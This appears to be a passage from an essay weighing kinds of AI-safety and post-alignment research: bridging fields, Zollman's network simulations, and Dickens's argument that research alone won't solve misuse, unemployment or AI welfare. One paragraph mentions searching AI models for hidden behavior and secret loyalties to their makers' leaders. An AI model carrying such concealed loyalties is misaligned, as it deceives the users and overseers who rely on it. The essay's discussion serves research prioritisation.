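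In the model, connecting communities may be the most valuable of the four kinds of work, although it looks modest. With 2,000 outsiders, raising *c* by one percentage point is equivalent to adding 20 safety workers. If *c* is already 0.3, direct work on the slow world is worth only half as much as work on the fast one, but raising *c* to 0.31 would still do as much good as adding almost ten people to the fast world. If three people can do that in a year, they should, even though the table implies that they should leave the slow world alone.

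The Congressional Budget Office could make such a connection by publishing estimates for rapid AI progress. A few analysts could start from economists' existing forecasts, but somebody would have to persuade the office to publish the results, and it may be reluctant to present such an uncertain scenario.

Closer connections between researchers can also make them more likely to settle on the wrong answer. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg, 2010) describes simulations by Kevin Zollman in which ten scientists share evidence and try to decide between two hypotheses. When everyone heard from everyone else, they agreed about five times faster than when each heard from only two neighbours, but they were wrong more often. An early misleading result could persuade the whole group before anyone had tested the alternative. Having a few people carry findings between fields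 is therefore probably better than merging the fields. Those people would also have trouble getting credit, because universities seldom promote anyone for bringing another person's discovery to a ministry.

Direct work is easiest to justify on problems that the responsible institutions have little incentive to address. Safety researchers already look for hidden behavior in AI models, and neither a government that wants obedient systems nor a company that sells them has much reason to search for secret loyalties to its own leaders. No one is responsible for studying how changes in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another, either. But outsiders can only develop a test and try it on open models. They need a legislature or a court to order its use on the systems that matter. Much direct work is therefore only the first step in filling a gap in coverage.

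Some evidence supports seeking out uncrowded work in general. In simulations from *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009), "mavericks" who avoided approaches others had tried did far better than "followers". However, the original model contained programming errors, so the result is weak support for a career decision.

### Whether research can solve these problems

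All four responses assume that a researcher's work can make a difference. Dickens (2025), in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, argues that it mostly can't if AI transforms the world within ten years. He defines post-alignment problems (which he first called "non-alignment problems") as the existential problems that would remain even if AI did what its developers intended. His list includes misuse, gradual disempowerment, permanent mass unemployment, the welfare of AI systems and serious moral mistakes. He compares them to philosophical questions that have seen little progress in 300 years. There are several such problems, and getting even one wrong could be catastrophic.

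The arithmetic of that last point is uncomfortable. Suppose there are five such problems, each with an independent 50% chance of being solved, and the future goes well only if all five are. The chance of success is about 3%. A project that raises one problem's chance to 60% adds 0.6 percentage points. Something that raised all five to 60% would add 4.7 points, more than seven times as much. Dickens therefore prefers measures that help with everything at once, and considers four:

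- research into which approach would help most, which soon stops being useful unless somebody acts on it
- a pause in AI development
- building AI of roughly human ability, using it to work on the problems, and perhaps pausing before going further
- steering much stronger AI towards solving the problems itself

He tentatively favors a pause, though he doubts it is achievable. He also isn't sure it would help, since most people don't care much about some of the problems on his list. The third option also needs a pause unless the problems are easier than they look. The fourth requires AI that is good at philosophy, and nobody knows how to train for that because nobody can reliably grade the results.

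Some replies deny that there is much to solve before strong AI arrives. One commenter argued that if people could solve these problems, human-level AI could too. That is plausible for AI welfare or ethics, provided somebody asks the AI and there is time to use the answer. It is less plausible for DNA screening, because legislators would still have to vote for even an excellent bill drafted by AI, and getting their votes has long been the obstacle.

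Another reply to *We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research* observed that half a dozen companies and a dozen governments could each afford to hire 10,000 philosophers and social scientists, and none has. This is a fair point against people who expect others to mobilise, but it doesn't show that the 10,000 would solve the problems.

Dickens's list mixes at least two kinds of problem. Nobody knows how to solve moral error or the welfare of AI systems, and his doubts about ten years of ordinary research seem reasonable there. For much of misuse and unemployment, people know several measures that would help but haven't taken them. He is right that research isn't the bottleneck for these, since more papers on why DNA sellers should screen their orders won't add much. But a screening law would help without a pause, and it is far easier to get than a pause. The five-problem calculation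 is also too pessimistic about these problems, because a country that handles mass unemployment badly in 2034 can usually try again in 2036.

Research on AI's harms has a mixed record, but its successes and failures follow a fairly regular pattern. The *Gender Shades* audit and the Microsoft-led study of DNA screening led to quick fixes, while DeepMind's warning about chatbots that seem human achieved very little for years. In the first two cases, the people who could fix the problem were easy to identify and had reason to act quickly, whereas the companies that could have acted on DeepMind's warning were earning money from the feature that caused the harm.

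Someone already researching concentrated power made a similar point in reply to Dickens. They wanted a global pause but had no idea how to bring one about, whereas they could see how their own research might reduce inequality. They thought research was most likely to matter when its author had considered who would read it and whether those readers could do what it recommended.

The objection is also weakest if AI develops slowly, which is the future that leverage-minded safety work discounts most. It depends on transformative AI arriving within a decade, whereas slower development may leave twenty years to study a problem, pass a bad law and replace it with a better one. The objection is strongest if AI arrives soon and alignment proves easy, because there would be little time to research the remaining problems and the companies expected to handle them would be focused on selling their products.
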